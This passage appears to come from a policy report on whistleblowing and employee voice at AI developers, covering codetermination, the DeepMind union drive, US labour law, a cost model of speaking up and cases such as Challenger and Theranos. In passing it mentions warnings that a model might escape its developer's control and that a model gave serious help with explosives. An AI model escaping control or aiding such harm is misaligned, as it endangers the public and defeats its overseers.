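German employees can also sit on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. In certain companies with more than 500 employees, staff elect at least a third of the board's members, according to Germany Trade & Invest. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they generally elect half, but the chair, whom the shareholders can choose, has the tie-breaking vote.

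A supervisory board can ask managers about anything that seriously threatens the company, so its members could question a launch that a works council has no right to discuss. Employee members also vote on who runs the company. However, they must keep its secrets, and their presence doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask the right question. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company was cheating on emissions tests.

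For now, this hardly affects frontier AI. The thresholds count employees in Germany, and the new Munich offices of OpenAI and Anthropic appear far below them. Google employs more people there, but employee members on a German subsidiary's board would oversee only the subsidiary, and the decision to release a model would still be made in California or London.

### What codetermination changes

IG Metall, Germany's largest union, says that companies with a works council pay more and are safer to work in. That comparison may mislead, because large and profitable companies are more likely to have a council. In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed studies that try to separate cause from effect. They found zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. They also found no effect of national reforms from the 1960s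 to the 2010s on the wider economy or on the quality of industrial relations.

In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring new small stock corporations to reserve a third of their board seats for employees, but kept the requirement for most older ones. The reform allowed one of the clearest tests of how these seats affect companies. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Jäger, Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with employee seats had roughly 40% to 50% more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery. The seats did not raise wages and had no clear effect on profits.

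In 1991, Finland gave employees in companies with at least 150 staff a right to representation, a formal version of what Hirschman called "voice". *Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, found that the law did not change how many people quit (Hirschman's "exit"), and that it improved job security, health and pay slightly at most.

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer suggest that codetermination changes little partly because the laws give employees little authority, and partly because the countries that pass them already have a lot of informal consultation. The second reason may not apply to an American AI company. None of these studies measured whether employees reported dangers or whether products became safer, so they cannot show what a council would do at an AI developer. They weaken the argument that employee representation deters investment.

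### The union drive at Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have works councils in Munich. Mistral is large enough that French law requires it to hold committee elections. In Zurich, staff in workplaces with at least 50 employees can elect representatives. These representatives have a right to be consulted on workplace safety and mass layoffs but cannot block a decision. Google employees in Zurich walked out over job cuts in 2023.

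The most ambitious attempt to organise is at Google DeepMind in London. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", and more than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. In early May, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind held a ballot on seeking recognition, which would give the union the right to negotiate for the workforce. Of those who voted, 98% were in favour, though Google pointed out that the wider staff had not voted.

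*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the union members made three demands. They wanted Google to restore a promise it had removed from its website in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher also hoped for a seat in deployment reviews or even on Alphabet's board. The campaign is mainly about military use, but a right to refuse and an independent body would also help an evaluator who did not want to approve a dangerous launch.

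On 20 May, Google said it would not voluntarily recognise the unions for bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It agreed to talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. This started a period of 20 working days, which both sides could extend, before the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee to force recognition, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). In *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), the Communication Workers Union predicted a formal ballot within months.

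The ballot, which covers about 1,200 people, was approaching by December. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites organisers who say management now argues that staff may bargain only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts they work on.

Management is broadly right about what the law can compel. A union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can make the employer negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Bargaining over anything else requires the employer's agreement. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes an earlier petition at Google UK that asked for bargaining on only those three subjects. That campaign reached the Central Arbitration Committee, whose decisions are published in *CAC Outcome* (2025), but Google still recognised no union in Britain in May 2026. Winning recognition at DeepMind would therefore give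 staff a negotiator and some bargaining power, but no immediate right to refuse military work.

Since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a majority of the votes cast to win a ballot, and no longer needs the support of at least 40% of the workforce (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*). Unions have also gained a right to enter workplaces. Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices, including King's Cross, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

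Union members at DeepMind have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work on products such as Gemini. British law protects a strike only if it is part of a trade dispute, which must mainly concern matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike to make Google leave a Pentagon contract might count as political and therefore be unprotected. In *BBC v. Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union threatened to stop the FA Cup final from reaching apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it could have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts.

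DeepMind's organisers are making a similar demand for a personal right to refuse work. The House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute merely by demanding a new contract term. But an evaluator's wish not to work on a weapon is closely related to the job, so demanding a right to refuse is probably a safer basis for a strike than demanding that Google restore its old promise.

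One resignation may have achieved more than months of talks. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had taken part in the union drive, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also disclosed the lifelong non-disparagement clause in her contract. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts as well as new ones.

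The organisers think they have leverage because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace. Other current and former Google employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their position since 2018. That year, a petition by thousands of staff and several resignations led Google to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. Both views may be right, since a leading researcher can find another job far more easily than most Google staff can.

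### Concerted activity in the United States

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects American employees' "concerted activities" for mutual aid or protection, even if they have no union. A company therefore generally cannot dismiss two engineers for jointly demanding shorter hours. An employee dismissed for this has six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board. Employees cannot sue under the Act themselves, and the board's general counsel decides whether to bring a case. If the case succeeds, the employee can get the job back and recover lost pay, but not punitive damages.

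The National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors, managers and supervisors. A supervisor can be anyone who uses independent judgement to assign or direct other people's work and answers for the results. Many experienced safety researchers lead small teams, so the people with the most authority to challenge a launch may not be protected by it.

The protest must also relate to the employees' own interests at work, which is a second difficulty for safety dissent. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that workers can campaign on wider political issues that affect them as employees, but said that at some point the connection becomes too weak. *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) shows where that point may lie. Two nurses called a state hotline because a nursing home was dangerously hot. The board decided that the Act did not protect the call, because the nurses were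 worried about the patients, not their own working conditions.

A public attack on the product is riskier. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets calling its programmes second-rate during a dispute over renewing their union contract. The leaflets did not mention the dispute, and the Supreme Court upheld their dismissal for disloyalty. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), sandwich-shop workers tied their criticism to their working conditions, with posters saying that staff without paid sick leave might be making customers' sandwiches while ill. A federal appeals court still ruled for the employer.

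If several evaluators in San Francisco protested that a model would help bombers, the company could compare them to the nurses. They would have a better case if they complained that managers gave them two days for tests that need two weeks, or punished colleagues for reporting bad results. Those are working conditions, even though the evaluators might be more worried about the public. The thousand or more AI employees who called for slower development in July 2026 could argue that systems able to automate AI research threaten their own jobs. That argument would be weak if their letter was mainly about the danger to everyone else.

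California law protects some political activity by employees, whether or not it concerns working conditions. Employers may not use the threat of dismissal to control this activity, which the state's courts have interpreted to include supporting a cause. The law would probably protect an employee who publicly backed a bill on AI safety, but it would be less reliable for someone who protested in the office against an employer's decision.

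Acting together in large numbers can protect employees when the law does not. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days. The board had not accused him of anything as specific as a failed safety test, and many of the signers had valuable shares at stake. Employees can use this kind of pressure to oppose oversight as easily as to support it.

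### Google's dismissals in 2024

On 16 April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins at the company's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. They were protesting Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and had dismissed about 50 within a week.

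No Tech for Apartheid, the group behind the protest, said some of those dismissed had only been bystanders. Google said it had confirmed that every one was involved in disruptive activity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the company was a business and not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

The dismissed workers filed charges with the labour board, which does not appear to have published a decision on them. Those who occupied offices have a weak case whatever their cause, because the Supreme Court ruled in *NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) that an employer may dismiss workers who seize its premises. Those who only wore a T-shirt or talked to the protesters have a stronger case, but they would still have to show that opposing a customer contract counts as mutual aid or protection.

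In 2019 Google dismissed several employees, some of whom had campaigned against selling cloud services to the US border agency. In 2021 the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board alleged that those dismissals were illegal. The parties later settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether staff may protest about what their employer sells and to whom.

### The SpaceX engineers and what their case means for xAI

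In June 2022, engineers at SpaceX circulated an open letter that called Elon Musk's public behaviour "a frequent source of distraction and embarrassment" and asked the company to apply its harassment policy consistently. SpaceX dismissed several of the people involved. In January 2024, a regional office of the labour board accused the company of illegally dismissing eight of them.

The SpaceX workers' case was stronger than the Google protesters' because harassment is plainly a working condition, but the labour board never decided it. SpaceX sued the board the day after the complaint, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and a federal appeals court kept the proceedings on hold in August 2025. In January 2026 another agency, the National Mediation Board, concluded that SpaceX was a common carrier by air, which would put it under the Railway Labor Act, the law for railways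 and airlines. The labour board dropped the case in February, saying it had no jurisdiction.

The Railway Labor Act protects employees who form or join a union, but it does not protect other collective protests as broadly. The eight engineers can still pursue their harassment suit in court.

SpaceX acquired xAI in the same month that the board dropped the case, but xAI's staff probably have not lost their protection as SpaceX's engineers did. The board's decision concerned only those engineers and set no precedent for a subsidiary. When a carrier owns another company, the Mediation Board normally asks whether the carrier controls it and whether its staff do work that airline or railway employees traditionally do. SpaceX controls xAI, but xAI's staff train chatbots, which is not traditional airline or railway work.

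The answer would be less certain if SpaceX moved xAI's engineers onto its own payroll, because the Railway Labor Act generally covers a carrier's direct employees. The engineers could still cite a 1963 appeals court ruling that the Act did not apply to Pan American's workers at a Nevada test site, whose jobs had nothing to do with flying passengers.

An xAI engineer would take a risk by relying on this argument alone. The labour board's general counsel would have to be willing to bring the case, and SpaceX has shown it will fight the agency in court for years. Devin Kim's lawsuit avoids the problem because it is based on California law, which applies to xAI whichever federal agency has jurisdiction over its parent.

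## What speaking up costs an employee, and studies of who does

Most employees who see a danger decide privately whether to say anything, and never go to court or join a protest. They have to guess how the company will react, how much they could lose and whether anyone will act on the warning. A simple model helps to separate these guesses and match each law to the one it affects.

### The expected cost of speaking

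Let *r* be the chance of retaliation and *L* the loss it would cause. The employee can then bring a claim, with a chance *w* of winning an award *A*. The expected cost of speaking is:

*r* × (*L* − *w* × *A*)

The employee speaks up if this cost is less than the value they place on preventing the harm, multiplied by the chance that someone heeds the warning.

| Term | Rules that change it |
|---|---|
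| Chance of retaliation (*r*) | Just-cause protection, works council hearings, anonymous channels and fines lower it |
| Loss (*L*) | Injunctions and longer visa grace periods lower it, and forfeiture clauses raise it |
| Chance of winning (*w*) | Broader protected disclosures, an easier burden of proof and a 90-day presumption of retaliation raise it |
| Award (*A*) | Doubled back pay and the inclusion of equity raise it, and caps lower it |
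| Chance of being heeded | Deadlines for a reply, and an authority with technical staff and the power to act, raise it |

A higher *w* or *A* also lowers *r*, because a company that expects to pay a large award has less reason to retaliate. The formula probably understates the cost for many people, because the loss comes immediately and any award comes years later, and an employee with a mortgage or a work visa may not be able to wait that long.

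Lawmakers can easily overlook how likely a report is to be acted on. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act the main deterrent to whistleblowing. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) also lists doubt that regulators will investigate as a deterrent, along with fear of retaliation and ignorance of the reporting programmes. In the model, doubling the chance that someone acts on a report encourages an employee as much as halving the cost of speaking up. Employees therefore have little reason to report to an office that has no power to stop a launch, even if the law protects those reports.

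### An example with Anthropic's pay

This example uses the self-reported median pay of $557,000 for an Anthropic engineer, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Those percentages match two job levels in InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, both with a base salary of $320,000. A senior engineer received about $250,000 a year in stock (44%), and a lead research engineer about $426,000 (57%). More senior staff therefore have a larger share of their pay at risk in equity.

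The table shows the expected cost in four situations for an evaluator on the median pay who has a 50% chance of being dismissed for making a report and, if dismissed, a 25% chance of winning a claim. These odds are illustrative. The ranges reflect the two equity percentages.

| Situation | Loss | Award | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year out of work, and the award covers all lost pay | $557,000 | $557,000 | $209,000 |
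| A year out of work, and the award covers only cash pay | $557,000 | $240,000–$312,000 | $240,000–$249,000 |
| The same, plus the loss of two more years' unvested shares | $1.05–$1.19 million | $240,000–$312,000 | $485,000–$566,000 |
| An equally paid job after two months, and the award covers only cash pay | $93,000 | $40,000–$52,000 | About $40,000 |

Leaving one year's equity out of the award adds only $31,000 to $40,000 to the expected cost, because the evaluator will probably not win anyway. The expected cost roughly doubles if the evaluator also loses the shares that would have vested over the next two years and the next employer does not replace them. Including all three years of equity in the award would reduce the expected cost by $92,000 to $119,000. Halving the chance of retaliation would reduce it by at least $240,000.

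An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance of being heeded would speak up in the first situation only if preventing the harm were worth about $2.1 million to them, and in the third only if it were worth roughly $5 million. Someone who expects a model to kill thousands of people may well accept that cost, but someone worried about a rushed test probably won't. The cost is therefore likely to deter people from raising modest concerns first, including some that managers could have fixed cheaply.

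The next job offer can matter more than all of this. If the evaluator finds a job within two months that pays 20% more, they make up the lost pay within a year of starting it. But if other companies see them as a leaker and they have to accept $200,000 a year less for five years, they lose another $1 million. The EU's Whistleblower Directive counts blacklisting as retaliation, but it is hard to prove why a company did not call an applicant back.

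Winning in court does not always make up for what an employee loses by speaking up. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* describes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. He brought two legal cases and won both, but received only about £10,000 and was still unemployed when the initiative published his story.

The pay figures also predate Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that staff options and stock units were worth an average of $43.9 million per employee, across about 5,300 employees. This average does not subtract what staff must pay to exercise their options, and early hires raise it. Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) reports that at least 400 employees will be worth $100 million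 or more.

This wealth could discourage or encourage dissent. An employee with millions in unvested shares could lose far more than the table shows. One who can already sell their shares may hardly notice a year without pay. Once any waiting period ends, the company no longer controls who can sell. Palazzolo asks in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether newly rich staff will leave. Those who stay may feel freer to object.

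### Who exposes fraud

Economists have mostly studied whistleblowing about fraud, where a court or regulator can often establish later what happened. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 cases at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) reports that employees exposed 17% of those cases, more than the SEC, auditors or the media did.

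This is far below the 40% of fraud that Ganz and Koch say whistleblowers expose. Their figure appears to come from a survey of fraud examiners that counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers. Neither figure measures how many employees knew about a fraud and kept quiet.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that 82% of the employees who gave their names said they had been dismissed, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite earlier research that found much lower rates of retaliation, between 6% and 38%. The rates probably differ because exposing a major fraud threatens a company much more than telling a manager about a small problem. The 50% chance in the pay example lies between these estimates.

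Financial rewards seem to encourage reporting. The False Claims Act lets people who sue over fraud against the US government keep part of the money recovered, and many of these cases concern health care. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studies the effect of appeals court decisions that increased cash rewards for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers filed more lawsuits afterwards, and the government investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the cases. If the rewards had mainly attracted weak claims, that share would probably have fallen. An employee of an AI company who reports a danger that breaks no law cannot earn such a reward, because there is no fraud and no money to recover.

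### When losing a job costs less

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested the effect of *L* more directly by studying large increases in US unemployment benefits, which reduce the income employees lose if they are dismissed. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. This suggests that at least some of the extra complaints were justified, although more inspections would find more violations even if the average complaint were weaker.

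The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. The model predicts this, because reducing the loss from retaliation matters more to someone who expects to suffer it.

Higher unemployment benefits would do little for the evaluator. California has long capped them at $450 a week for up to 26 weeks, or about 2% of the evaluator's annual pay. Protection for unvested shares or an injunction requiring the employer to keep paying the salary would be closer equivalents.

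Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied whether workplaces became safer in states that adopted the public-policy exception to at-will employment through *Tameny* and similar rulings. They estimate that the exception's spread explains 14% of the fall in fatal workplace injury rates between 1979 and 1994. The estimate does not isolate the effect of whistleblowing, because the exception also protects workers who claim compensation for injuries, which gives employers a separate financial reason to prevent accidents.

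### The experiment on unfounded reports

Employers worry that a poor performer who expects to be dismissed will file a report to gain protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested this in a laboratory experiment with 600 people, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, they put participants into groups of four: an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander.

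The employer could break a rule for profit at the bystander's expense. The employee decided whether to report the employer, and the prosecutor decided whether to pay for an investigation. The employer could then dismiss the employee, unless the rules of that version protected them. In every round, the employee had an even chance of being less productive than a replacement, so the employer often had an ordinary reason to dismiss them.

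The table compares three of the versions.

| Outcome | No protection | Any report gives protection | Only a confirmed report gives protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees report real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| More productive employees report real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Less productive employees make an unfounded report | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| More productive employees make an unfounded report | 14% | 38% | 5% |
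| Prosecutors investigate after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% |
| Employers of less productive employees break the rule | 38% | 39% | 20% |
| Employers of more productive employees break the rule | 42% | 56% | 46% |

Protection for any report led to more true reports, but also to many more unfounded ones, and prosecutors investigated a smaller share of reports. The chance that real wrongdoing was both reported and investigated, calculated by multiplying the two rates, fell from about 71% to 63% for less productive employees and barely changed for more productive ones. The share of employers who broke the rule rose from 42% to 56%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

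This is the best evidence for the employers' worry, and it reveals a weakness in the simple model. If a law makes reporting too easy, the people who receive the reports may stop taking them seriously, and honest employees are then less likely to be heeded. In another version, each investigation cost the employer money, but conscience did not restrain participants, who made about as many unfounded reports as before.

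But the experiment made lying unusually attractive. Any report guaranteed the employee's job for that round, and unfounded reports carried no penalty. Real statutes protect employees only if they have a reasonable or good-faith belief in what they report, and the employer can still dismiss them for an unrelated reason. A researcher who makes a baseless claim to expert colleagues also risks their reputation.

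Protecting only confirmed reports worked best in the laboratory but would work poorly for AI. Repeating the test can confirm the explosives finding, but there is no quick way to confirm a prediction that the next model will escape its developer's control. Investigators also make mistakes. When Mechtenberg and colleagues had investigations miss 30% of real wrongdoing, employers broke the rule more often, 32% of the time with less productive employees and 65% of the time with more productive ones.

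### What AI staff say about staying silent

In a Movchan Agency survey, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

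The 82% figure probably overstates silence about safety, because it would also count someone who kept quiet about an inaccurate chatbot. The reasons for silence are more informative, and suggest that AI workers worry about their next job at least as much as about their shares, as we would expect from the pay example.

University of Manchester researchers interviewed engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. Many described safeguards they wanted to add but felt they couldn't, according to the university's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026). Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations where raising concerns "costs you professionally". Interviews can show how this happens but not how common it is, and the engineers came from many kinds of company, not only AI developers.

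AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Microsoft's AI division. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how companies handle their concerns. They do not appear to have published results yet.

### Warnings that are forecasts

Many concerns inside AI companies look very different from fraud. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models.

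Managers can dispute a forecast more easily than a test result, so an employee who warns of a future disaster is less likely to be heeded. A retaliation claim is also harder to win, because the employee has to show that the belief was reasonable without pointing to a broken rule. If the disaster never happens, the warning may have been wrong, or the company may have listened and prevented it. Researchers therefore cannot do what Mechtenberg and colleagues did and sort these warnings into true and unfounded ones.

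This also strengthens the employers' case. Delaying a launch over a mistaken forecast is expensive, and managers who receive many such forecasts may start to ignore them, as the prosecutors did in the laboratory. An evaluator can reduce the problem by separating what a test showed from what they fear will follow. In the explosives example, managers can check that the model gave serious help, even if they disagree about how many people would use it.

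### Leaks and internal channels

Employers also worry about leaks. A company that finds an employee copying test results cannot easily tell whether the copies are for a regulator, a journalist or a competitor. AIWI identified 16 cases, mostly at AI companies, in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

In one of those cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal material and work out which employees had seen the information. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in finding people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could identify someone who had lawfully and anonymously reported a danger. Employees who know about the tool may therefore think retaliation is more likely.

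Making internal reporting easier does not seem to cause more reports to outsiders. Stubben and Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies. An earlier draft covered about 900 companies' systems and found that more active use was not associated with more whistleblowing to regulators, according to their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018).

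Companies that used their internal reporting systems substantially more (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. Better-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so the reports may not explain the whole difference. Lawsuits are also a poor measure of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

AI companies would get these benefits only if staff used the channels. According to *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many current and former insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said that even asking how the procedure worked felt uncomfortable.

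## Whistleblowing cases from other industries

Surveys and experiments reveal little about where a particular warning gets lost. Some disasters and frauds in other industries are better documented, because inquiries and courts made people explain what they had known and whom they had told. Three of the cases below happened in the United States, where employers could dismiss many of the staff involved at will. The other two happened at Volkswagen in Germany and Olympus in Japan, where employees had much more secure jobs.

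### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket built by the NASA contractor Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but the company's engineers had known since 1981 that gas sometimes got past them. Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that six months before the accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if nobody fixed the problem.

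The day before the launch, forecasters predicted far colder weather than at any previous launch. The engineers expected the cold to stiffen the O-rings, and the worst leak so far had happened at 53°F (12°C), the lowest ring temperature yet. But gas had also leaked on a 75°F day, so they could not prove that cold was the cause.

The engineers had almost no legal protection if they objected. *Utah Employment Law After Berube* (Anderson and Gavre, 1989) says that at-will employment appeared to govern all non-union jobs in Utah until 1988. An employer could dismiss someone for good cause, bad cause or no cause at all, as Durham (1989) wrote for the state's Supreme Court in *Berube v. Fashion Centre, Ltd*. Congress passed a law against reprisals by government contractors, but it applied only from October 1986, according to notes in the United States Code (2010). Congress extended the law to protect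 reports of dangers to public health or safety in 2008.

They objected anyway, and in a conference call that evening Thiokol recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F. One NASA manager said he was appalled, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's $800 million contract was up for renewal that year. Its managers asked for a five-minute break, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Bob Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol had done this "to accommodate a major customer".

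When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the engineers, told Michigan Public that he still regrets not saying there was a dissenting view. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. According to KPBS's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021), he later said he had refused to sign the launch approval, though a NASA manager testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature.

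Less than two weeks after the accident, a NASA official at a closed hearing left out the engineers' opposition to the launch. McDonald, who was sitting at the back, stood up and told the commission about it. Thiokol had ordered its engineers not to speak publicly, and two who talked to NPR stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs.

In May, McDonald and Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol had moved them to jobs with no NASA contact, which they considered a punishment. The company denied punishing them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thiokol Aide Denies Pair Were Punished*, but more than 30 senators protested and NASA's inspector general investigated. The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) reports that Representative Edward Markey threatened to bar Thiokol from government contracts unless it restored both men to their positions. Thiokol then made McDonald a vice president in charge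 of redesigning the joint.

Boisjoly sued Thiokol, and a federal judge dismissed his claims without a trial (Winder, 1988, *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*). The judge accepted that threatening an employee's job and removing him from an investigation was "certainly not desirable behavior", but did not think it outrageous enough to support a claim for emotional distress. The federal laws against punishing witnesses carried criminal penalties but gave Boisjoly no right to sue. His claim that Thiokol defrauded the government by selling it defective rockets failed because NASA already knew about the defects, partly from Thiokol's own reports.

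A modern retaliation statute would probably have helped Boisjoly after the accident. Winder quotes the head of Thiokol as saying that the company had wanted to keep the engineers away from NASA because they were testifying and "being somewhat critical" of it. That statement would come close to an admission of retaliation under today's contributing-factor test.

Such a statute is much less likely to have stopped the launch. Boisjoly told the commission that managers were entitled to overrule an engineer, and in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* he wrote that everyone who opposed the launch had used the normal chain of command. He believed they had reached the people with the power to stop it, but four senior NASA officials never heard about the objections. These included the launch director, who testified that he would not have launched if he had known how the cold could affect the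 seals.

NASA later changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team, which addressed the failure more directly than protection from dismissal would have. But the change did not settle who bears the burden of proof. Russell said NASA had in effect asked the engineers to show that the O-rings would fail, which was impossible. An AI evaluator would be in the same position if managers demanded proof that a model will cause a disaster.

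### Theranos

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Two young employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw in 2013 and 2014 that its devices gave unreliable results. According to KQED, Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz was on the board, said Theranos routinely discarded outlying values from the reports that were supposed to validate its tests.

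Both worked at will, but California's general whistleblower statute suited their case better than it suits most AI safety concerns. Federal rules set standards for medical laboratories, so a bad test could break the law, and the statute had also covered reports to managers since January 2014. It was less clear whether the statute protected former employees from threatening letters. Both had also signed confidentiality agreements, and Congress did not create immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials until 2016.

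Shultz emailed Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on 11 April 2014, after eight months at the company (KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos* (2016)). He also complained to New York State under an alias. He and Cheung resigned that spring. Cheung later testified that she had left because her managers ignored her (Law360's *David Boies Threatened Theranos Whistleblower, Jury Told*). Both then spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*.

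The worst pressure came in 2015, a year after they left. Theranos accused Shultz of leaking trade secrets and breaking his confidentiality agreement, and its lawyers pressed him to name other sources. He said private investigators followed him, and he and his family spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. In Boston College's *Theranos Whistleblower Shares His Story*, he recalled being unable to talk to family or friends and sometimes sleeping with a knife beside his bed.

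Theranos's lawyers also threatened to sue the widow of one of the company's scientists unless she stopped "these actions", according to a letter quoted in Techdirt's *Theranos's Insane Campaign To Punish Whistleblower*.

Cheung received a similar threat. After the letter arrived, she wrote to federal regulators about the blood tests, according to *Tearful Theranos Whistleblower Says Boies Threatened Suit* (Atkins, 2022). Inspectors visited the laboratory soon afterwards and found practices that put patients in immediate danger. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its devices, and regulators revoked the laboratory's certificate. Juries convicted Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, of fraud in 2022. Shultz told Boston College that once he went public, other biotech companies offered him jobs.

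Stronger dismissal law would have made little difference, because both employees had resigned before the threats began. The trade-secret immunity of 2016 would have helped with reports to federal and state regulators, but not with what they told Carreyrou. A rule that made companies pay the legal costs of people they wrongly threaten might have helped more. Theranos does not appear to have sued either employee, and it had little need to, because just responding to its lawyers cost Shultz's family more than most junior laboratory staff could raise.

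About a year and a half passed between Shultz's email and the federal inspection, and patients received unreliable results throughout. Legal threats began too late to explain most of that delay. Confidentiality agreements may explain some of it, as may the difficulty two junior employees had working out which regulator to approach.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

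Several people at Boeing had seen part of the problem. In its 2020 report on the 737 MAX, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked by email whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

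Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle that assembled the aircraft, warned Boeing about different problems, the exhausted workers and growing number of manufacturing mistakes he saw there in 2018. Official investigators did not blame the crashes on these problems, so Boeing might not have discovered the flaw in MCAS even if it had acted on his warning.

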